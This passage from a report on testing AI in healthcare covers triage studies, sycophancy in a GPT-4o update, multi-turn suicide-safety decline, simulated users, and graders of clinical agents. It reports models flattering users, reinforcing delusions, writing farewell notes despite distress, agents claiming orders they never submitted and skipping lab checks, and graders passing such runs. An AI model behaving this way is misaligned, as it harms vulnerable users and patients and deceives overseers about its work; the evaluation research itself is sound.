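| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The first row is Mount Sinai's strongest emergency result. With the same prompt and the same requirement to answer with a letter, the six other models recommended emergency care every time, while ChatGPT Health usually didn't, so the format alone can't explain the difference. ChatGPT Health might have done better in free text, as three models did on the Macquarie group's asthma case. But that is less likely because the explanations it wrote before choosing a letter described the patient as stable enough to avoid the emergency department, or at least as not in immediate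 danger.

The symptom-only asthma case is much weaker evidence. In every format, most of the other models' answers also recommended less than emergency care. The vignette omits the raised carbon dioxide and the poor breathing test result but keeps the label D, and the Macquarie physician did not consider emergency care the only defensible answer. Without this vignette, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls from 52% to 37.5% (18 of 48). That is still serious for the cases tested, but it comes from three vignettes.

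The replication shows that the format can change the measured rate, but not that the format caused ChatGPT Health's failures. Its 17% is not directly comparable with Mount Sinai's 52%, because the replication used only the reference variant and left out the other 15. In that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies (25%). With one response per vignette, that is too little data to say whether it did worse than the other models. Claude's results with misleading remarks suggest that the reference variant may be easier than the others, at least for some models.

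Fraile Navarro and colleagues also write that identical advice scores as D when a model gives a letter and as C when it answers in prose. They acknowledge elsewhere that the models produced a new answer in each format, so the advice may have changed. They show the same caution in the paper's title, which in an earlier version gave the cause as the format and "not model capability" and now says "not only model capability".

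Researchers could test whether the forced choice of a letter was at fault without collecting new answers, because Mount Sinai published all of ChatGPT Health's responses, each with an explanation and a letter. Physicians could read the 64 emergency explanations with the letters hidden and decide how urgently each one tells the patient to seek care. If the explanations often pointed to the emergency department when the letter was C, the forced choice would be at fault. This test would still not show what ChatGPT Health would have asked or advised in a longer conversation.

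### Later tests

OpenAI has since changed its health products, so the January results may no longer describe them. In June 2026, the company said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in free ChatGPT, performed about as well as OpenAI's frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In July, it announced a dedicated space for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Neither announcement includes a repeat of the Mount Sinai test. The hospital plans further work in areas including children's care, medication safety and languages other than English (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*).

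In tests, newer models still under-triage, some much more often than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on patients' questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. The test used different cases and did not include ChatGPT Health, so it can't show whether that product has improved.

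A model's stated confidence may be a poor warning that it has under-triaged a patient. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant after the team accounted for differences between vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency.

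Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test in which models can ask follow-up questions the most important missing experiment. They propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a model asking for a glucose reading always gets the same answer. *ELICITED* (2026) is a step toward such a test. It uses interactive cases built from health records, in which models gather information before choosing one of five urgency levels. It also measures how large the errors are, since sending a critically ill patient to the second most urgent level is less dangerous than sending the same patient to the least urgent one. Some models that often under-triaged made fewer large errors than their overall rate would suggest. Most models with enough severe errors to analyze were at least as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their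 severe errors. For those two models, low confidence might help identify cases that a clinician should review.

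## Mental-health conversations and failures found in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

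*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Results generally looked good in offline tests, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts before release. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people who had the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company went with the users' reactions and launched the model.

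A more accurate grader would not have fixed this gap in coverage. The A/B test also had a weakness, because OpenAI judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had partly trained the update on. Such ratings can favor agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the test whether or not it was good for them.

The rollout ended on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had learned from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behavior problems that it can't measure precisely. The second change may matter more, because sycophancy tests only detect sycophancy, and the only warning before this launch came from testers who noticed something they couldn't categorize.

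### Why single replies are not enough

Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a different weakness. ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. It might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

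A single-turn test can't register this because it sends the model one message with no history and grades one reply. Let p₁ be the chance that the first reply is unsafe, p₂ the chance that the second is unsafe if the first was safe, and so on. For a conversation with n replies:

chance of at least one unsafe reply = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The single-turn test estimates only p₁, the chance that the first reply is unsafe. If every reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the model scores 99% on the test, but 39% of conversations with 50 replies contain an unsafe one. If the chance climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over those 50 replies, the share rises to about 64%, but the test score stays at 99%.

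Some failures appear only across several replies. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA-MH* that an answer can be acceptable once but harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it without addressing the user's risk. Users may also mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many messages about something else. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 therapists and trainees rated replies by OLMo-2-32b, an openly developed model. As users gave more signs of suicidal thoughts over several turns, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

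OpenAI, Google and other companies face several lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with chatbots, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). The allegations concern what caused the deaths, and testing a model's replies can neither confirm nor refute them.

### Short and long tests of the same models

Anthropic has published results for the same Claude models on three tests about suicide and self-harm. The first uses a single message that shows clear risk, and the second uses scenarios that unfold over several turns. In the third, the model takes over real conversations, some of which an older Claude model had handled badly. Users had shared these conversations anonymously through a feedback button. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

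| Model | Single message | Several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models perform almost equally on the single-message test, but Opus 4.5 outperforms Opus 4.1 by 30 and 55 percentage points on the other two. The first column alone would make Opus 4.1 look nearly as safe as its successors.

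Some of Opus 4.1's 41-point drop may come from a harder standard rather than from conversation length. The multi-turn test includes less urgent scenarios and has more requirements, such as asking clarifying questions and helping without being overbearing.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, isolated the effect of conversation length better by adding earlier messages to the same stretches of conversation. They selected 589 stretches of about 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. After each user message, the model under test received the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 graded the reply for a particular behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The researchers then discarded the reply, so the next test continued from what the original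 chatbot wrote.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases. This rose to 41.1% when the model also received the previous 350 messages. A longer history tends to contain more bad replies by the original chatbot, which a model might imitate, so Moore and colleagues ran an analysis that accounted for those replies. Another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. They detected no effect on sycophancy or on helping users to cause harm.

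Two features of the design make the 11-point rise less certain. Only stretches from late in a long conversation have 350 earlier messages, while the baseline seems to include other stretches too, so the two rates may partly describe different conversations. The grading method also matched human labels only 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566. Moore and colleagues used cut-offs that favor precision, so the grader is usually right when it reports a behavior but misses some instances. These misses make the measured rates of harmful behavior too low, but they also make failures to discourage self-harm look more common than they are, so the failure rates of 30.0% and 41.1% may both be too high.

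The study also shows that a test built from known failures can easily exaggerate progress. Every model tested endorsed or encouraged delusions less often than the chatbots in the original logs, where the rate was 86.2%. But GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and its rate was only 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. They had chosen those parts of the conversations because the chatbot behaved badly in them, and it doesn't behave equally badly every time. GPT-5.4's rate of 15.6% is still a large improvement over 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline than 86.2%.

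Newer models don't always do better. OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo had a lower rate (32.3%) than GPT-4o. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, got worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's own site. A company that builds a chatbot on the same model may need to write similar instructions.

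### OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a broader set of tests. They cover suicide and self-harm, emotional reliance on AI, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. For each area, the company wrote a taxonomy (a detailed guide to good and bad responses) and had outside experts review it.

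OpenAI then evaluated an updated GPT-5 in three ways. It used an automated test to score the model's responses to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how often the model's responses in real traffic did not comply with the taxonomy, and compared that rate with the rate for the August version of GPT-5.

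| Area | Automated test: compliant responses, August version → October version | Clinicians: drop in undesired responses from GPT-4o | Real traffic: estimated drop from August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | 80% |

The automated scores suggest larger gains than the clinicians found. For severe symptoms, non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians found a drop of 39%. The different starting points in the two columns probably don't explain the gap. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies, so the clinicians' figure should be the larger one. The clinicians may have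 reviewed different cases or applied a different standard. The 92% compliance rate is measured against OpenAI's taxonomy, and clinicians might approve of a smaller share of responses.

Clinicians also disagree with one another about these responses. OpenAI reports that they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. It doesn't report kappa, but if two clinicians call the same share of responses desirable, chance agreement is at least 50%, so kappa is at most (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.42 for 71% agreement and 0.54 for 77%. As with HealthBench, matching such labels is only weak evidence that a grader is right.

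OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the scores don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use. The traffic estimates are meant to do that, but they depend on finding very rare conversations. The company estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million messages, it finds 90 of the 100 real cases along with about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of flagged messages are real cases. Stricter settings would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases, probably including many in which the user only hints at the problem. The estimate leaves out any failures in the missed conversations.

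The October tests address some of the earlier gaps. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard release testing. It also built a set of long conversations from real situations in which failure was likely, and estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. However, the published comparison of long conversations concerns requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, a fairly explicit kind of danger. A chatbot might slowly reinforce a delusion without ever receiving such a request.

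OpenAI has since worked on using context to recognize dangers that become clear only over several messages. It reports that this work improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. Part of the work uses safety summaries, which give the model relevant context. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so the model may sometimes rely on a mistaken account of what the user said.

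### Simulated users

A fixed list of test messages can't adapt to a chatbot's replies. One solution is to have a second language model play the user and answer the chatbot's questions. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health, does this to assess how chatbots handle suicide risk.

Its May 2026 version has 100 personas, or descriptions of users. Clinicians set the mix at 30 personas with a high risk of suicide, 30 with medium risk, 30 with low risk and 10 with none. The no-risk personas test whether chatbots detect risk where there isn't any. The personas also differ in age, isolation, recent events and how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns each.

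A third model grades each conversation on whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and keeps to the proper limits of an AI. The grader answers up to 35 narrow questions, most of them yes or no, instead of applying a whole rubric at once. It starts with the most serious failures. If it finds one, it rates the chatbot "High Potential for Harm" in that area and moves on to the next. It gives a rating of "Best Practice" only if it goes through all the questions for an area and finds no failure. Developers can see which question a chatbot failed, but not any further failures in the same area.

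This structure seems to have helped the grader considerably. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial with 15 clinicians. The grader matched clinicians' ratings of how well the chatbot probed for suicide risk in only 41% of conversations, and their ratings of how supportive it was in 60%. Spring Health then narrowed the questions and trained the raters.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested the revised method on 90 conversations, each rated by three of six clinicians. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o, as grader, and the clinicians' majority verdict. As with the Japanese version of HealthBench, comparing the grader with settled labels makes its agreement look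 higher. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Agreement on the most dangerous replies was weaker. Four model graders missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians had rated "High Potential for Harm". In 27.5% of the clinicians' own disagreements, the most common kind, one chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm". All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together, so clinicians elsewhere may agree less. The study also used an earlier version of the test with only ten personas.

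The simulated users were less convincing than the grader. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at an average of 2.89 on a scale of 1 to 5, and their most common complaint was repetition. Bentley and colleagues had told some simulated users to be guarded about suicidal thoughts and others to be open, but the clinicians' impression matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings. People who barely hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognize, so if the simulated users speak more openly than real ones, the test will make chatbots look safer than they are.

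*SimAI* (2026) builds each simulated patient on a network that links thoughts, emotions and behavior. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees rated its patients more authentic than those of competing systems. But Belli and colleagues observe that clinicians mostly know how patients talk in therapy, and that people are usually more direct with chatbots. A simulated user can therefore seem realistic to a therapist without writing much like a real chatbot user.

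VERA-MH's conversations are also too short to show what happened in Moore and colleagues' test with 350 additional messages. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test can't cover what a chatbot retains from earlier ones. It grades only the chatbot's text, leaving out features such as the crisis banner that appeared inconsistently in ChatGPT Health.

Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behavior, tried to make its simulated users more like real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, which it used to adjust its simulations. It ran more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models and measured 14 behaviors. According to Axios, recent models were far less likely than older ones to explicitly encourage suicide or to reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when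 the user's distress should have been apparent.

The same reply often contained both help and harm. A model might urge the user to seek support and then write the note anyway. That reply would get full marks under a rubric that only awards points for mentioning a crisis line, so a test needs a separate criterion for what the model supplied. The test should also count unnecessary refusals, as Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends, because otherwise a chatbot could score well by answering every sad message with a hotline number.

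### Samples of real conversations

Real conversations contain things that nobody would think to put in a persona. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) describes a user of the mental-health chatbot Ash who had a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier, a separate program that checks for signs of self-harm, was not triggered.

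Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. They drew 20,000 conversations at random, half from September 2025 and half from December, and ran a model grader on each one four times to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

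Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800. The 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases where Ash had to respond without the classifier's help, the failure rate was 3.75%.

The grader may also have missed cases, so clinicians reviewed another 600 random conversations without seeing its verdicts. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The grader had caught all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. The rule of three therefore puts the upper limit on failures at 0.5% of all conversations.

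That limit is much less reassuring than it sounds, because only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk. A chatbot that never offered help would have failed in just 1% of the sample. Someone in danger needs to know the failure rate among risky conversations, and six successes with no failures are compatible with a rate as high as 39%. A chatbot that failed that often would still succeed six times in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). To lower the upper limit from 39% to 5%, clinicians would need about 60 confirmed cases without a failure, and they would have to read some 6,000 conversations to find them. The audit also counts a conversation as a success if Ash offered crisis resources, whatever else it wrote.

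Tests on real and simulated conversations can give different impressions. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic also had the models take over real conversations in which an older Claude model might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes Haiku's higher figure to training that made the model push back more, sometimes too much.

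Each source of real conversations also leaves people out. Ash's users chose a mental-health app, the people in Moore and colleagues' study had already come to harm, and Anthropic's conversations came from people who pressed a feedback button. Companies could sample from all their users, but then strangers would read what people wrote in a crisis, often without those people knowing. Sharing only anonymized patterns, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with Transluce, protects the conversations, but outside researchers then learn only about the patterns the companies thought to look for.

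A long conversation can identify someone through the details of their life, even after names are removed. Moore and colleagues ran automatic tools over their logs, and eight members of the team then checked the selected stretches by hand. They could check 20 messages reliably but not hundreds, so they published the short stretches and withheld the longer histories. Other researchers can therefore repeat the main test, but not the one that showed more failures in longer conversations.

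## AI agents acting on patient records

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software as well as write replies. In a hospital, it might look up test results in a patient's electronic record and order drugs, tests and referrals. Evaluators have to judge the sequence of steps the agent takes, because a dangerous step can be undetectable from its final message, or even from the order it places.

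*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a test of such agents, includes a task in which the agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium for every 0.1 of the shortfall. With a threshold of 3.5 and a level of 3.2, the right order is 30 mEq. An agent that orders 30 mEq without looking up the level leaves the same order, so the order alone doesn't show whether the agent checked. If it does this for a patient whose potassium is already high, the extra dose could cause a fatal heart rhythm.

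*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, published in November 2026 by Neda Ghafouri of the University of Central Florida, measures how well different evaluators notice unsafe actions. Ghafouri copied correct runs, planted one fault in each copy, and compared how often each evaluator flagged the copies and the originals.

### How the study made its faulty runs

MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by physicians and a simulated record system with de-identified data from 100 real patients. An agent has eight rounds to look things up, submit orders and finish. The benchmark's own grader is a conventional program that compares answers with a key and applies handwritten rules to the content of each order. Only three of the original tasks call for a drug order, so Ghafouri added 15 about replacing potassium or magnesium.

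Two agents, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B, each attempted all 315 tasks twice, for a total of 1,260 runs. The benchmark's grader accepted 587 of them. Ghafouri wrote a stricter program, the step checker, which can read the full patient record. It checks that the agent opened the right patient's record, looked up the required result before ordering, calculated the dose correctly, reported values that match the record, and submitted every order it said it had submitted.

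Only runs that passed both programs could serve as originals. Where the agents had produced no suitable run, Ghafouri used a scripted one. Of the 193 originals, 137 came from agents and 56 from scripts, but 32 of the 34 with a drug order were scripted. The results on wrong doses are therefore little evidence of how agents get doses wrong by themselves.

| Planted fault | What the altered run does | Copies | Final answer unchanged |
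|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Looks up or orders for another patient | 60 | 50% |
| Wrong dose | Orders ten times too much or too little | 18 | 100% |
| Wrong unit | Keeps the number but changes the unit, such as mEq to mg | 60 | 100% |
| Ignored result | Orders when the result says not to, or fails to order when it should | 60 | 100% |
| Skipped check | Places the order without the required laboratory lookup | 38 | 100% |
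| Misreported value | States a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 0% |
| False completion | Reports an order that it never submitted | 60 | 72% |
| Wrong code | Orders a different test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% |

Another 60 copies contained harmless edits, such as fields in a different order, to check that graders weren't reacting to any change at all.

### What the model graders could see

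Six openly available models graded the runs: two from the Qwen3 series, two from gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma with medical training. Ghafouri tried three prompts: one for an overall verdict on whether the run was correct and safe, one with instructions to examine each step, and one with a safety checklist. Ghafouri also varied the amount of evidence given to the graders. The table shows their average results with the step-by-step prompt.

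| Evidence | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | False alarms | Critical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
| Also the agent's lookups and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

Critical misses are unflagged faults at the highest of four harm levels, which covers permanent injury and death. Only 12 of the 416 faults are at that level, and nine of those are wrong doses. Ghafouri assigned the levels by rule, and no clinicians reviewed them.

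The last two columns need to be read together. Graders that saw the lookups and orders but not the responses had no critical misses, which sounds ideal until one notices that they also flagged 39% of the correct runs. Paired discrimination accounts for this:

paired discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

Paired discrimination comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer-support agent. One small model caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs, so it caught faults by flagging nearly everything. In Ghafouri's study, when a fault leaves the final answer unchanged, a grader that is given only that answer receives the same text for the faulty copy and the original. Its paired discrimination must then be about zero, however many faults it flags.

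The record system's responses made the largest difference for misreported values, because without them a grader has nothing to compare the reported value with. The prompt mattered much less, changing paired discrimination by at most 0.10 when the evidence was the same. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation makes a false number more believable. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of web-browsing agents, where model graders sometimes accepted an agent's mistaken account of its actions.

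The graders also differed from one another. With all the evidence and the step-by-step prompt, gpt-oss-120b caught 96% of faults and flagged 14% of correct runs, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b caught 71% and flagged 1%. MedGemma did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only grader to miss critical faults, passing four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

### Why each method misses different faults

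The next table compares the three methods on the same faults. The last column gives the share of them that a majority of the six model graders flagged.

| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Step checker | Majority of model graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | 100% | 100% | 85% |
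| Skipped check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| False completion | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a check because it examines only answers and orders, and both were correct. It caught everything else because it has the answer key. A hospital has no such key for its own patients, so the 91% doesn't indicate how well a similar program would work there.

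The step checker works without an answer key by comparing the agent's lookups and orders with the patient's record. This is enough to catch every skipped check, wrong dose and false completion. But the checker's rules don't cover whether a code refers to the right test or drug, so it missed all 60 wrong codes.

The model graders caught all of those. MedAgentBench usually states the correct code in the task, so a grader can detect a different one without a specific rule. The graders also caught every wrong unit, most of which the checker missed.

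Their 95% on skipped checks is more surprising, because Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that model graders were close to chance at noticing when an AI-written clinical note left out something from the consultation. Detection recovered when the system first listed the facts and then looked for each one in the note. The tasks in MedAgentBench are short and often name the result the agent has to look up, which may help graders in the same way.

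The model graders' main weakness was in judging runs with misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found that nine mentioned the contradiction with the record. In those nine cases the grader had detected the error but not counted it as a safety problem, so better instructions might help more than a better model.

The checker and the majority vote of the model graders together catch 97% of the faults without the answer key, when a flag from either one counts. The missed 3% must all be misreported values, about 12 of the 60, because at least one of the two methods caught every copy of every other fault type. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the graders might help them catch some of the missed values.

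The checker helps so much because its weaknesses differ from the graders'. Adding more model graders helps less because they tend to miss the same faults. The best single grader had a paired discrimination of 0.81, and combining all six raised it only to about 0.85.

The 97% doesn't account for the checker's false alarms, and the study's design can't measure them. Every original had to pass the checker to enter the test, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. To measure false alarms, clinicians would have to review a sample of ordinary runs that the checker flags.

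### Nine accepted runs with a missing lookup

Ghafouri also applied the checker to the agents' unaltered runs. It flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, seven by Qwen3 32B and two by gpt-oss-120b. In all nine, the agent was correct to place no order because the patient did not need treatment, but it had never retrieved the laboratory result that would have shown this. An agent that did the same for a patient with dangerously low potassium would leave that patient untreated.

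The 1.5% is low partly because many of the tasks, such as recording a blood pressure, involve no laboratory check that an agent could skip. The nine runs also differ from the planted version of the fault, in which the agent always places an order without a lookup, giving a grader something visible to question. In the nine runs, the agent correctly placed no order. The study did not report whether the model graders would have flagged these runs, so their 95% on planted skipped checks may not apply.

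Some of the planted faults resemble common natural ones. Across all 1,260 runs, including those the benchmark had rejected, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most frequent problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and orders that the agent reported but never submitted.

Mohammadi's customer-support test gives a more direct reason for caution. A grader told to check each step flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of 13 that occurred naturally. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. None of the planted cases followed this pattern. The gap is large, though there were only 13 natural cases and the same model served as agent and grader.

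### The price of warnings and rules

When faults are rare, most warnings are false, as with the signs of psychosis in ChatGPT's traffic. At the detection and false-alarm rates in Ghafouri's study, a quarter of Gemma 3's warnings would be real if 1% of runs contained a fault, and 63% would be real if 5% did. In 10,000 runs with a 1% fault rate, gpt-oss-120b would catch 11 more faults than Gemma but flag nearly 1,400 correct runs instead of about 260. A hospital might accept the extra false warnings for drug orders but not for routine referrals.

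Rules have a different drawback, which is that someone has to foresee each fault and each legitimate way of doing the task. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the support agent to use its tools in a set order. The rule flagged all 50 planted faults of the type it was meant to catch and none of the clean runs, but the clean runs all followed the same script. When it was applied to a real agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those 27 may have contained real faults, but a rule this strict will also penalise agents for doing the task safely in another way.

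Neither method in Ghafouri's study tests whether an order takes effect, since MedAgentBench's server acknowledges orders without saving them. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making the tools fail and then inspecting the record. When an order times out, the agent sees the same error whether or not the order went through. If it did go through, trying again creates a duplicate. One Qwen3 agent with ordinary automatic retries created duplicates in 51 of 60 such tests. A safeguard that first compared the record before and after the attempt produced no duplicates. But when the record system was slow to display the saved order, all four models tested with the safeguard failed all 60 tests.

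### Longer tasks and messier records

MedAgentBench tasks take only a few steps. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks, divided into 670 checkpoints, that require an average of 27 tool calls each, including lookups and orders. Programs check the orders in the record, and model graders assess the reasoning and the notes. When the two strongest agents failed at placing an order, they had usually written the right action in the patient's note but never created the order. A grader that read only the note would have passed them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found the same kind of false claim in agents that talk to patients.

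Model graders can also credit an agent with actions it never took. In *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), a simulated emergency department, a program used the log of the agent's actions to recheck 44 criteria that model graders had marked. The two methods disagreed on 63 verdicts, about a quarter of the total. In 73% of the disagreements, the model grader had passed the agent by citing actions that don't appear in the log. Errors in the program explained about 8%. Where the log shows whether an agent placed an order, evaluators should probably rely on it and use model graders only for questions that need interpretation.

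Unsafe shortcuts may be much more common in complicated work than in Ghafouri's figure of 1.5%. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 hospital cases. The systems reviewed each case and answered a question about it, with "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" among the possible verdicts. Clinicians had listed forbidden shortcuts, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when the researchers stopped counting correct verdicts that involved a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7%, close to the leaders, to 57.9%, below most of them.

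In customer service, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes. Its definition of a violation is broader and includes false statements to the customer and unanswered questions. A model grader made most of the judgments, so some of the reported violations may be grading errors.

CliniCARE-Bench's stricter measure excludes answers reached through forbidden shortcuts, but it still counts as correct some that no hospital should rely on. One patient had liver disease and fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had tested the fluid, so the record couldn't show whether it was infected. Seven systems gave a definite verdict after wrongly ruling out infection. Three correctly answered "lack of data", but the grader found that they had completed none of the five required steps. The stricter measure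 still counted their answers as correct because they had taken no forbidden shortcut.

Such steps are also hard to judge. When five models graded the CliniCARE-Bench runs, they disagreed on 16% of the criteria. In a separate review, experts had already marked the most disputed criteria as too vague, and Chatrath and colleagues now send such criteria back to clinicians for rewriting.

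## Law and finance, where experts dispute the right answer

In 2025, three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee and a fourth model each marked their work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) reports that the committee gave the best of the three draft judgments 37 points out of 100 and the worst 8, while the model grader gave the worst one 85.

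### Three draft judgments

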